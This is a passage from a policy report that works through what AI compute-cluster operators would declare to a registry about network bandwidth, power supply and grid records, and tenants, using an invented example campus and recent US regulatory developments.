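These numbers are easy to misread because makers quote NVLink in bytes per second, adding both directions together, but usually quote the network between racks in bits per second in one direction. Blackwell's 1.8 terabytes per second is 7.2 terabits per second in one direction, nine times the speed of the network between racks. The form should ask for every speed in bits per second in one direction.

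The third layer is the fiber between buildings or campuses, which all the chips share. Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, quotes a Microsoft executive who put the capacity of the company's long-distance AI network at up to 400 Tbit/s. If the example campus had a link that fast, each chip's share would be about 8 Gbit/s. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s between pairs of regions in its largest clusters, which would be 317 to 952 Gbit/s for each chip on the example campus. Fiber between sites can therefore be as fast as the network inside a building if a company pays for enough of it.

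### Finding the bottleneck

A network's speed depends on the cables between its switches as well as on the port on each chip. Suppose eight chips each have an 800 Gbit/s port, with four chips on one switch and four on another. The chips on each switch can send a total of 3.2 Tbit/s. If the cables between the switches also carry 3.2 Tbit/s, every chip can send to the other side at full speed, and engineers call the network non-blocking. If those cables carry only 0.8 Tbit/s, the network is oversubscribed 4:1, and each chip gets 200 Gbit/s when all of them send across at once.

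Bisection bandwidth measures the same thing for the whole network. It is the one-way capacity between two equal halves of the machines, split so that this capacity is as low as possible. In the example, it is 3.2 Tbit/s with the full set of cables and 0.8 Tbit/s with the smaller set.

Large clusters often have bottlenecks like this. Lockwood describes a Meta cluster of about 24,000 GPUs in *Meta's H100 clusters*, built from units of 3,072 GPUs with 7:1 oversubscription between units. By late 2025 Meta had built non-blocking clusters of 18,000 GPUs that filled entire buildings, according to its *OCP Summit 2025* (2025). In this newer design, the links between those clusters and the layer that joins them are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5:1.

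If the example campus has 800 Gbit/s ports, a non-blocking network in each building and an oversubscription ratio of 4.5:1 between Building B and Building A, then Building B's 20,160 chips share 4,480 cables to Building A. If all of them send to Building A at once, each gets 178 Gbit/s. One job could still use both buildings, but its software would have to keep most of the traffic within each building.

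### What the operator would report

| Field | Entry for the example campus |
|---|---|
| Speed per chip within a rack | 7.2 Tbit/s |
| Speed per chip between racks | 800 Gbit/s |
| Speed per chip between buildings | 178 Gbit/s, when all of Building B sends at once |
| Largest group at full speed | 30,240 chips (Building A) |
| Largest group the cabling can join | 50,400 chips |
| Switches between racks | 4,078, each with 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s |
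| Links leaving the site | Two of 800 Gbit/s, both to a telecom company's exchange |
| Partitions | Three, one per tenant, set in software |

"Full speed" needs a definition, or operators will choose their own. A reasonable definition is that every chip in the group can send data to any other at its port's full rate while all the others do the same.

Switch counts help officials check the other entries. In a common design, each switch in the bottom layer serves 32 chips and has 32 cables going up, so Building A needs 945 of them. The middle layer needs another 945. The top layer connects to 30,240 cables from below and 4,480 from Building B, which requires 543 switches with 64 ports each. Building A therefore needs 2,433 switches in total, and the same calculation gives 1,645 for Building B. If an operator with 4,078 such switches claimed that its racks worked separately, an official should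 ask what the switches were for. Officials would also need to know the network's design, since Microsoft says it can connect very large clusters with only two layers.

### One job on two campuses

Suppose the largest tenant also rents a second campus and wants to train one model on both. The usual method gives each campus a full copy of the model and half of the training data. After each step, the campuses exchange gradients, the corrections to the model that each has calculated from its own data. A model with 10¹² parameters has as many gradients, and at two bytes each they come to

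10¹² × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits.

| Link between the campuses | Time to exchange 16 terabits |
|---|---|
| 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes |
| 300 Gbit/s | 53 seconds |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds |
| 400 Tbit/s | 0.04 seconds |

If the chips compute for five seconds and then wait ten seconds for the gradients, training takes three times as long. Distance matters much less. A signal in fiber needs about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

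One way to avoid the wait is to lay more fiber. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical network of 23 sites along 4,800 km of cable, with 6,000 Tbit/s between neighboring sites. It could synchronize a model 72 times larger than the one above in about 0.22 seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 chips at three sites, calls such dedicated networks impractical because they are expensive and use bandwidth inefficiently. That may be true for a company that rents its chips, but Microsoft and Meta are already building dedicated networks. Microsoft has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*.

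Better software can also hide the delay. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. Each site added up its own gradients before sending them, and the GPUs kept computing during the exchange. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site.

Google has gone further by exchanging data less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper, explains that each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The software divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step to a central program, which merges the versions and returns the result. This way, the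 groups exchange the whole model only once every 24 steps. They can also use different generations of chips, so a registry should allow for clusters with more than one type of chip.

With steps of five seconds, the two campuses would have 120 seconds to exchange their 16 terabits, and a link of 133 Gbit/s would be enough. It's still uncertain whether this would work for a model that large. In Google's paper, the method matched conventional training for models with up to nine billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size in the example. Even if it works, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because a single campus is simpler to run.

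### Why link speed is a poor test

The Commerce Department's proposed definition of a large cluster covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, as quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. If A is connected to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Two campuses of 30,000 chips each, with a combined capacity of 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, could train a model together over a 133 Gbit/s link. Because that link is below the threshold, the campuses would be counted separately, and neither would qualify as a large cluster. The definition doesn't make clear whether ten 100 Gbit/s cables count as 100 or 1,000 Gbit/s, or whether fiber between cities is "data center networking".

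Lowering the limit to 1 Gbit/s would catch Google's experiment, but it would also join most of the country's data centers into one cluster, since they can all reach each other over the internet. A registry should therefore use the network to decide which chips at one site belong together, and ask operators directly about joint work between sites. Linked campuses would then share a cluster number whenever one job ran across them, however slow the link.

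That rule depends on honest answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers to stay below reporting thresholds, much as money launderers split their deposits. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. It concedes that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive and that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks. Officials could at least use the list of links leaving each site to see which sites have unusually fast connections to each other.

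### Partitions that software can change

The operator of the example campus has divided its network into three parts so that tenants can't reach each other's machines. The cables are all still in place, and only switch settings keep the parts separate. As configured, no part reaches the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. The operator could delete the partitions after filing its declaration and have a cluster above the threshold the same day.

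NVIDIA's manuals show that partitioning a cluster's network takes little work. *NVLink Partition Management* describes how to divide a rack of 72 GPUs into two groups of 36 by typing commands on a switch and then resetting the GPUs. This requires no recabling, although the manual warns that it disrupts running work. For InfiniBand networks, NVIDIA advertises a tool that isolates tenants with a single click. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations*, tenants can also manage the partitions among their own machines through software, so the operator may not make every change itself.

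Some networks can also redirect light from one fiber to another. Google's *TPU v4* (2023) describes a switch that does this in milliseconds with tiny mirrors. *Shiftfly* (2026) proposes a similar network that would rearrange its connections each time a job is scheduled. Because jobs last from minutes to days, an annual declaration of the current connections could be out of date within an hour.

The largest group of chips that the cabling allows changes much more slowly than the present configuration, and an inspector can check it by tracing cables. Officials should compare the size of this group with a legal threshold. The operator would measure it by counting every chip that software or an optical switch could connect without anyone adding a cable or a switch. The present configuration still shows how tenants share the site, but the operator could log it and file only a snapshot.

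Declaring what is possible can make a site look more dangerous than it is, since three competing tenants are unlikely to pool their chips. An operator could also understate what is possible by unplugging the 4,480 cables between the buildings before filing and plugging them back in later. At five minutes a cable, ten technicians would need about 37 hours. The switch count would also be useful here, because empty ports would give officials a reason to ask about them.

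An operator that only runs finished models could prove that its groups of chips were small by physically limiting the network between them. Scher and Thiergart propose special equipment with a visible switch between a fast setting and a very slow one, such as 1 megabit a second. They calculate that a group of 128 chips would have to exchange 131 gigabytes a second with other groups to train a large model conventionally, but would need only 85 kilobytes a second to receive users' text when running one. Loading the model at the slow setting would take about 75 days, so they would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, with cameras and inspections to confirm which setting is in use.

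### What operators would resist disclosing

Companies already publish some of these fields. Microsoft has disclosed the speed of its links within and between racks, and Meta has disclosed which chip its switches use and how oversubscribed its network is. Operators would probably object more to handing over full wiring diagrams, which competitors could copy, or the routes of fiber cables, which a saboteur could cut. The Commerce Department asked for comments on the broader question of how to collect and store sensitive data under its proposed rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

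A registry could accept ranges instead. The operator would say whether the largest group its cabling allows can do less than 10¹⁹ operations a second, between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, or more. It would give the total capacity of its links to other sites as below 10 Gbit/s, between 10 Gbit/s and 1 Tbit/s, or higher. It would also say whether any partitions are physical or set in software. The example campus would be in the top range for both figures, with software partitions. The operator would keep the full diagram on site and file only its hash, as with the list of serial numbers.

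## Declaring the power supply and grid connection

Power is the hardest item in a declaration to hide, because somebody else usually has to deliver it. Locked halls and relabeled servers can conceal chips, but a 120 MW campus needs high-voltage lines, large transformers and a utility that has planned for the load well in advance. Power also has the most existing paperwork, much of it created before any chips are installed. This paperwork gives only megawatts, so to estimate the number of chips, an official has to know which megawatts a record refers to and which chips are using them.

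### The records in the order they arise

A developer first files an interconnection request with the utility, stating where the site will be, how much power it will need and when. The utility and the grid operator then study whether existing lines and power stations can supply the site, and what they would have to build if not. If the project goes ahead, the utility and the developer sign an agreement that caps the site's demand. Once the utility energizes the site, a meter records how much power it takes. The bills show the energy used and often the highest demand.

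The table shows what these records might contain for the example campus. The operator originally wanted a third building.

| Record | Entry for the example campus |
|---|---|
| Interconnection request | 180 MW for three buildings |
| Study | 150 MW available with a new substation; more would need a new line |
| Agreement | Up to 150 MW |
| Energization | Building A in March 2025, Building B in January 2026 |
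| Metered demand | 120 MW at the highest point |
| Bills | 788,400 megawatt-hours over a year with both buildings running |

Paid electricity bills are more reliable than grid connection requests because they show that a site used the electricity, while a request may describe a building that never gets built. Officials who want to know where clusters will be in three years still need the requests, because the bills for that period won't exist yet.

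### From megawatts to chips

The conversion takes one multiplication:

site power = number of chips × IT power per chip × PUE.

The IT power per chip has to include the chip's share of everything around it. Suppose that a chip on the example campus draws 1.2 kW itself, that its share of the server's processors, memory and fans is 0.5 kW, and that its share of storage and network equipment is 0.28 kW. The total is about 1.98 kW, so

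50,400 × 1.98 kW × 1.2 = about 120 MW.

To estimate the number of chips from the power supply, an official divides 120 MW by about 2.4 kW per chip and gets roughly 50,000. The most likely mistake is to use only the 1.2 kW from the chip's data sheet, which would double the estimate to 100,000.

An error in the PUE matters less. The official would estimate about 55,000 chips with a PUE of 1.1 and 43,200 with a PUE of 1.4. Companies usually publish an annual average, but cooling uses the most power on hot days, so the operator should report the PUE at the time of the peak.

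The hardware generation makes a bigger difference. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, or 1.25 kW per chip, and the table adds 0.15 kW for storage and network equipment. The last row assumes a future chip that is twice as fast as the campus's original model and needs 3 kW.

| Chips installed | IT power per chip | Number on 100 MW of IT load | Dense 16-bit operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
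| H100s | 1.4 kW | about 71,000 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Campus's original model | 1.98 kW | 50,400 | 1.26 × 10²⁰ |
| Future model | 3 kW | about 33,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

The site with the most chips would have the least computing power, and it would be the only one below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. A figure for electrical power alone is therefore consistent with a wide range of computing power. Once the operator has declared the chip model, the same formula is useful for checking the declared number of chips.

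### Which megawatts

Companies and journalists often quote a site's "capacity" without saying which figure they mean. For the example campus, the word could refer to any of five figures, and dividing each by 2.4 kW per chip (2.38 before rounding) gives very different chip counts.

| Figure | Meaning | MW | Chips implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | What the developer first asked for | 180 | 75,600 |
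| Contracted | The most the utility has agreed to supply | 150 | 63,000 |
| Connected | The combined rating of all installed equipment, including spare cooling units | 135 | 56,700 |
| Peak | The highest demand actually reached | 120 | 50,400 |
| Average | The year's energy divided by 8,760 hours | 90 | 37,800 |

Only the peak gives the right answer, because every chip was running at the time. The average is too low because chips are sometimes idle or waiting for data. If the tenants never ran all their chips at once, even the peak would be too low.

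Grid operators already try to collect some of these figures separately. PJM (2025) asks companies that submit load forecasts to give both capacity and demand values, and to say how quickly each site will build up to full load. A compute registry should ask for all five figures in separate boxes, because cluster operators given only one box would choose whichever figure suited them.

### Generators and batteries

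The meter can also miss power that the site produces itself. Suppose the campus had gas turbines that supplied 50 MW behind the meter. The utility would record a peak of 70 MW, and an official would estimate 29,400 chips instead of 50,400. To get the true load, the official would need

grid power + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − power sent back to the grid.

Batteries distort a site's metered peak power more than its total energy use. A 30 MW battery could hold the metered peak at 90 MW while every chip kept running. It would have to recharge later, so the year's bills would show at least as much energy as before.

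On-site generation can also affect the charges for using the grid. The grid operator PJM used to let customers subtract an unlimited amount of behind-the-meter generation at one location from their load when it calculated their transmission charges. Federal regulators have since accepted a threshold of 50 MW, which does not count on-site backup power, according to the National Law Review. A registry should ask for the load before any subtraction, because a billing figure may already leave some of it out.

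Most large sites also have backup generators, usually diesel, for when the grid fails. US officials estimated in October 2026 that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation was available nationwide, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. That is enough to supply about 290 campuses like the example, though the estimate isn't broken down and may include generators at hospitals and factories. It excludes turbines that supply a site every day, because those are already in use.

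The government made the estimate because grid operators may need backup generators during a supply shortage. In a shortage that month, an emergency order let PJM call on them from October 13 to 16, as a last resort before declaring the most serious level of grid emergency. To use them, a grid operator has to know where they are, how long their fuel will last and how many hours their air permits allow them to run.

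### What the operator would report

All the entries below are invented, but they are consistent with the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry for the example campus |
|---|---|
| Utility and account numbers | One utility, two accounts |
| Points of connection | Two, both at 138 kilovolts |
| Requested, contracted and connected power | 180, 150 and 135 MW |
| Peak and average power | 120 MW and 90 MW |
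| PUE at the peak | 1.2 |
| Ramp dates | Building A: 72 MW by September 2025; Building B: 48 MW by June 2026 |
| Contracted but unused | 30 MW, held for a third building; no date |
| Backup generation | 60 diesel generators of 2.5 MW; permit allows 100 hours a year |
| Behind-the-meter generation | None |
| Batteries | 30 MW for two hours |
| Fuel contracts | Diesel on site for 48 hours; supplier must refill within 24 |
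| Use of the power | AI computing in all 20 halls |
| Other requests for the same project | None open |

The operator could fill in nearly all of this from its agreement with the utility, its bills and its permits. It should attach the agreement, because a registrar can ask the utility to confirm it without visiting the site.

### NERC's alert of May 4

NERC, which writes the grid's reliability rules, has listed in detail the power data it thinks grid companies need. The list is in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a Level 3 alert, the most serious of NERC's three levels. An earlier alert had asked grid companies how they handled large loads, and their answers showed that most lacked adequate procedures for computing sites.

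The new alert went to companies that own, plan and operate the grid, since data centers were not yet on NERC's own registry. Recipients had to acknowledge it by May 11 and answer a questionnaire by August 3. NERC could not penalize them for ignoring the recommended actions themselves. It wanted grid planners to collect the following from each computing site:

- the lowest and highest expected demand in each season, with a schedule if the site will grow
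- the share of power that goes to IT equipment at different levels of load, and preferably what the rest is for
- the fastest rate at which demand can rise or fall, in megawatts per minute
- how the site's power supplies and cooling respond to a fault, including when they disconnect and reconnect
- any on-site generation, and when the site would switch to it
- what the site is for, such as AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing, with percentages if it has several uses.

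The second item gives the same information as the PUE. On the example campus, the IT share at full load is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. A planner who knew the peak demand and the split between uses would need only the power each chip draws to estimate the number of AI chips. NERC doesn't ask for the chip model, presumably because a transmission line carries the same load whichever chips cause it.

The alert also recommends testing each new site at full load and at no load where possible, with its computing equipment installed and running. A registry should ask for the results. They would give officials a measured peak power draw before the site has a full year of electricity bills, and an operator would find it very hard to pass the full-load test without the equipment installed.

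### Registration with NERC

NERC can only recommend actions in its alert, so it has also been trying to bring data centers under its binding rules. In April it proposed to register computing sites of at least 20 MW that were connected at 60 kilovolts or more and had over 1 MW of IT load. In August it raised the minimums to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. At 2.4 kW per chip, that increased the size of the smallest covered site from about 8,400 chips to 21,000.

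Brinckman, of the utility CenterPoint Energy, presented the figures behind the change. NERC expected US data center load to reach 79,502 MW by the end of 2027, of which 41,827 MW was already active. The 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of the total, and Texas's 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. NERC's choice seems reasonable for grid reliability, but it leaves out about 11,300 MW, the equivalent of 94 example campuses, and much of that could be in buildings of just under 50 MW. This gap could be acceptable for a registry of large training runs if the registry had its own threshold in operations per second.

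FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the federal energy regulator's order of July 16, made NERC's own timetable binding. NERC had planned to finish the first standards and the registration criteria by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary deadline provides. FERC noted that computing sites had already caused or contributed to several grid disturbances. The order required NERC to file the first standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for a second set by March 1, 2027.

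The first set has three standards. One covers connection studies and the data for computer models of the grid, another covers operating data and communications, and the third covers protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they passed their final ballot by October 15. They then needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC filed its proposals with FERC in November, as Patel reports. In an August presentation, Brinckman estimated that FERC would approve them in the first quarter of 2027.

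If it does, the owners and operators of large sites will have to supply much of what the May alert could only recommend collecting. NERC's registry has no fields for chips or tenants, but a national compute registry could use it as a list of sites that should have filed.

### PJM's Large Load Registry

T&D World reports that FERC approved PJM's registry sooner, on October 9, three days before its planned start. PJM (2026) proposed the registry in an August filing, which defined a large load as one with a combined peak of at least 50 MW at a single electrical site. PJM counts all affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as one site, so a company can't stay under the threshold by building several smaller data centers side by side.

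Buildings A and B of the example campus are about 250 meters apart. If the campus were in PJM's territory, they would count as a single load of 120 MW. If the two buildings belonged to companies unrelated to each other, Building B's 48 MW would fall below the threshold and would not be counted. PJM has said it will keep looking at groups of unaffiliated loads that are close together.

The operator does not have to file. The duty falls on the load-serving entity, which is the company that supplies the site's electricity, and PJM can check the entry with the local utility or the site itself. The proposed fields include

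- a description of the load and its location
- the date each stage goes into service
- every point of connection
- the peak load in megawatts and the ramp schedule
- the technical details of its live metering
- backup generation, with its fuel and permit limits
- contracts between the site and its supplier
- contacts at the companies that deliver and supply the power.

PJM also wanted to record how much new generating capacity each site had paid for. Under its plan, new large loads that brought too little new capacity would have been the first to reduce their demand in a shortage. FERC rejected that part because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and seemed to discriminate against large loads. The registry remained, and on November 16 PJM proposed also using each site's entry as the baseline for its current service and studying any request for more, according to The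 Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

False statements to federal energy regulators or PJM can bring penalties of over $1.5 million per violation per day, which would give even the owner of a very large campus a reason to correct its figures. The Commerce Department's proposed survey of computing clusters carried a maximum fine of only $10,000.

In a June draft, PJM (2026) planned to post its registry's contents on its website and to require sites already in service to register by March 1, 2027. Under the August version, PJM would instead publish only totals for each utility's area, as far as confidentiality rules allow. PJM also expects to give each site a random identifier, which would let a power plant's owner link its plant to a customer without naming the customer. A compute registry could use similar identifiers when it exchanges data with utilities.

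PJM polled its stakeholders in July, and 54 of the 66 who responded agreed that large loads should have to register so that data centers would bear the cost of the new capacity they need. Sixteen of those 54 were end-use customers, although they may have been factories rather than data centers. Companies may be more willing to register if they would otherwise have to pay for capacity built for others.

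PJM can share these entries with state commissions, utilities, its market monitor and FERC under confidentiality rules, but a new agency running a compute registry would need a legal right of access or each operator's written consent. PJM also covers only part of the country. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, signed on December 3, will add computing sites to utilities' annual federal returns nationwide, but these returns are unlikely to replace a record of each connection.

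### Projects that never open

Interconnection requests can greatly overstate how much computing will be built. A developer that wants one campus may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get power first. If the example campus's developer had asked three utilities for 180 MW each, the utilities' combined forecasts would have shown 540 MW of new load for a site that now peaks at 120 MW.

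In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 gigawatts of that growth. If only a tenth of the data center growth came from duplicate requests, utilities might prepare for 25 campuses that nobody intended to build, each the size of the example. In January, PJM (2026) told FERC that it was improving its treatment of duplicate requests, along with its assumptions about how quickly sites ramp up and how much of their capacity they use.

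California's SB 886 requires disclosure of duplicate requests for one project. A federal registry could extend this requirement to duplicates in different states, which a single state has difficulty detecting. The developer would give the project one number, include it in every request and withdraw the remaining requests after signing an agreement. Grid operators are also trying to discourage speculative requests. The six regional operators that answered FERC's June orders on large loads propose tools such as upfront deposits and proof that a project is ready, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A deposit discourages requests that a developer doesn't take seriously, but a wealthy company might still pay three deposits to get one early connection.

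Capacity can also go unused after a developer has signed for it. The example campus's operator has booked 30 MW that it doesn't draw, enough for another 12,600 chips. It may be waiting for equipment, or it may want to keep the power from a competitor. The Department of Energy has urged FERC to take such changes of plan seriously. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the department thinks continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" could help assign the costs of new generation to the customers responsible. The same information would be useful in a compute registry, because unused capacity shows where a cluster could grow without a new connection.

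### Loads that look alike

If an official applied the formula to a 120 MW cryptocurrency mine without knowing what was inside, the result would also be 50,400 accelerators. Bitcoin mines mostly run chips that perform a single kind of calculation and can't train a model. An ordinary data center may be full of storage and web servers, with few or no accelerators.

Grid records don't always separate AI computing from other uses of power. Texas's 75 MW threshold doesn't distinguish computing from other industry, and PJM asks only for a description of the load. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC's standards would cover data centers, AI facilities and crypto operations. NERC's alert has the best field for separating them, which is the percentage of each use. A compute registry could improve on it by asking for the use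 of each hall, since a campus might have accelerators in one building and mining machines in another.

These uses can also change. An AI company that doesn't want to wait for a new grid connection may be attracted to a crypto mine, which already has land, transformers and a grid agreement. After a conversion, the site could draw the same 120 MW under the same agreement, and its electricity bill wouldn't show that it now held tens of thousands of accelerators. NERC's alert recommends that planners require a new review when a site switches from crypto mining to AI training, for reasons of grid stability. The operator should also report the switch to the compute registry.

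### Sites off the grid

A campus that made all its own electricity would be missing from most of these records. It would have no interconnection request, no utility bill, and no electricity supplier to report it to PJM. It would also be absent from NERC's registry. A developer might choose this arrangement because the wait for a grid connection is too long, but it would also suit an operator that wanted to avoid attention.

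A site without a utility connection would still need fuel. If its gas turbines turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, generating 120 MW would take 300 MW of gas, or about 24,600 million British thermal units a day. That normally requires a pipeline, a supply contract and an air permit. The compute registry should therefore require a power declaration from every site above its threshold, whatever the source of the electricity. An operator without a utility would report each generator's output and attach its fuel invoices. The gas supplier's invoices would be the closest thing to an independent measurement, because the generator readings would come from the operator's own instruments.

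## Naming tenants and large customers

The data center company pays the example campus's electricity bill, so the bill contains no information about the three tenants whose chips use the power. Operators will probably be more reluctant to declare their tenants than anything else on the form, because doing so would disclose their customer list.

### Four kinds of user

Some companies lease whole data center halls and bring their own racks. The operator sells them space, power and cooling, and may never see their chips. Others reserve thousands of chips for months from a cloud company that owns the machines. The cloud company knows which chips each of these customers has, because it has to prevent anyone else from using them.

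Resellers buy or lease capacity and rent it out under their own names. Short-term cloud customers open an account, provide a means of payment, and rent a few chips by the hour. A large cloud company may have thousands of short-term customers, but a registrar would learn very little from their names about who can train a large model.

On the example campus, the largest tenant is an AI developer that leases Building A for its own racks. The second largest is a cloud company with five halls in Building B. It rents 6,000 of its 12,600 chips to another AI developer for three months and the other 6,600 to short-term customers. The smallest is a startup that has taken the last three halls for nine months and uses leased chips.

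### From the landlord to the developer

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has a chain of this kind. The buildings belong to a joint venture of the builder Crusoe, the investor Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds run by Blue Owl, which also owns most of Hyperion. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and runs the cloud service. OpenAI uses that service and was running its first training and inference jobs there by September 2025.

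The table shows what each party in such a chain would normally know.

| Party | Knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | The lease and the power each hall draws | Who rents chips from its tenant |
| Cloud company | Every chip, and which customer has it | What the customer's jobs are for |
| AI developer | Its own jobs and its own customers | Who has invested in the building |

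If a registrar asked the landlord of the Abilene site to name its tenant, the correct answer would be Oracle. OpenAI, Oracle's customer there, would be named only if Oracle also had to file. The companies have publicized this arrangement, but a registrar could not count on that at every site.

Richardson and colleagues note that earlier researchers proposed having data center operators keep records for governments, verify AI companies' promises about their computing, and enforce rules on it. A registry would need records from both the company running the building and the cloud company, because the building's operator often can't name the cloud company's customers.

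### Which tenants are "major"

A registry has to decide which tenants are large enough to name. The table applies four possible tests to the example campus.

| Test | AI developer | Cloud company | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the site's chips | Named (60%) | Named (25%) | Drops out (15%) |
| 10,000 chips | Named (30,240) | Named (12,600) | Drops out (7,560) |
| A contract of one year | Named (ten years) | Named (five years) | Drops out (nine months) |
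| 10²⁶ operations over the contract | Named | Named | Named (4.5 × 10²⁶) |

The startup's total is its number of chips multiplied by their speed and the 273 days of its contract. The startup does not meet three tests, but even at 40% of that theoretical maximum it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

The result of a test based on share depends on the size of the site. If the operator built a third building with 12,600 more chips, the cloud company's share would fall from 25% to 20%, and it would drop out of the registry even though it still had the same number of chips.

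A customer's share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or revenue. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the condition as at least 51% of revenue from outside China. Suppose the cloud company's largest customer pays $3 an hour for each of its 6,000 chips, while the short-term customers pay an average of $2.50. The largest customer has 48% of the chips but provides 52% of the revenue. If that customer were Chinese, the cloud company would meet the GPU condition but not the revenue condition.

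A tenant could easily avoid a minimum contract length by signing an 11-month contract and renewing it. Total computation is closest to what officials want to know about training, but it also includes small clusters that run for a long time. About 1,270 of the campus's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and their owner might be using them only to answer customers' questions with a finished model.

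A better test would be to name anyone who has at least 10¹⁹ operations a second of capacity (4,000 of the campus's chips) for a week or more, counting renewals as part of the same contract. That would cover all three tenants and the cloud company's largest customer. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take nine days even on the whole campus, so the one-week minimum would not exempt anyone doing one.

Enforcing export controls would require a lower threshold. BIS's limit for Chinese customers of foreign data centers equals about 300 of the campus's chips. A customer with 3,900 chips would have about 13 times that limit but still fall below the 4,000-chip threshold. A registry could set the threshold at 300 chips for customers whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country and 4,000 for everyone else. Operators would then have to find out where the ultimate parent of every customer with over 300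 chips is based.

### What the declaration would contain

| Field | AI developer | Cloud company | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | As in the lease | As in the lease | As in the lease |
| Country of registration | United States | United States | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | None; thousands of shareholders | Canadian telecom group | Japanese trading company |
| Chips held | 30,240 in halls 1–12 | 12,600 in halls 13–17 | 7,560 in halls 18–20 |
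| Contract dates | March 2025 to February 2035 | January 2026 to December 2030 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Right to sublet | No | Yes | Only with the operator's consent |
| Broad purpose | Training and inference | Resale | Training |
| Large customers of its own | None | One, with 6,000 chips for three months | None |

The country of registration and the parent need separate fields because a company can be registered in one country and have a parent in another, as with the startup. The ownership and control tests used for the site's owners would also identify the parent.

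Officials should use the last row to see who controls chips, but leave it out of the site's total because including it would count those 6,000 chips twice.

### What the law has tried

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers carry out the same identity checks. The rule was still a proposal when the administration changed a year later. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The companies probably had no general duty to report at that point, since such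 a duty would have made the bill largely unnecessary.

US export controls did not clearly cover rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips therefore seemed free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia.

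The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS treat this kind of rental much like an export. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, but lets BIS choose which chips, countries and uses to include. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mint reported in mid-November that it had not cleared the Senate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The AI Overwatch Act has provisions with a similar aim, and Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach that act to the annual defense bill. Neither act was law in early December.

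The 300-chip limit comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued before Congress acted. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. It applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover systems with generative models.

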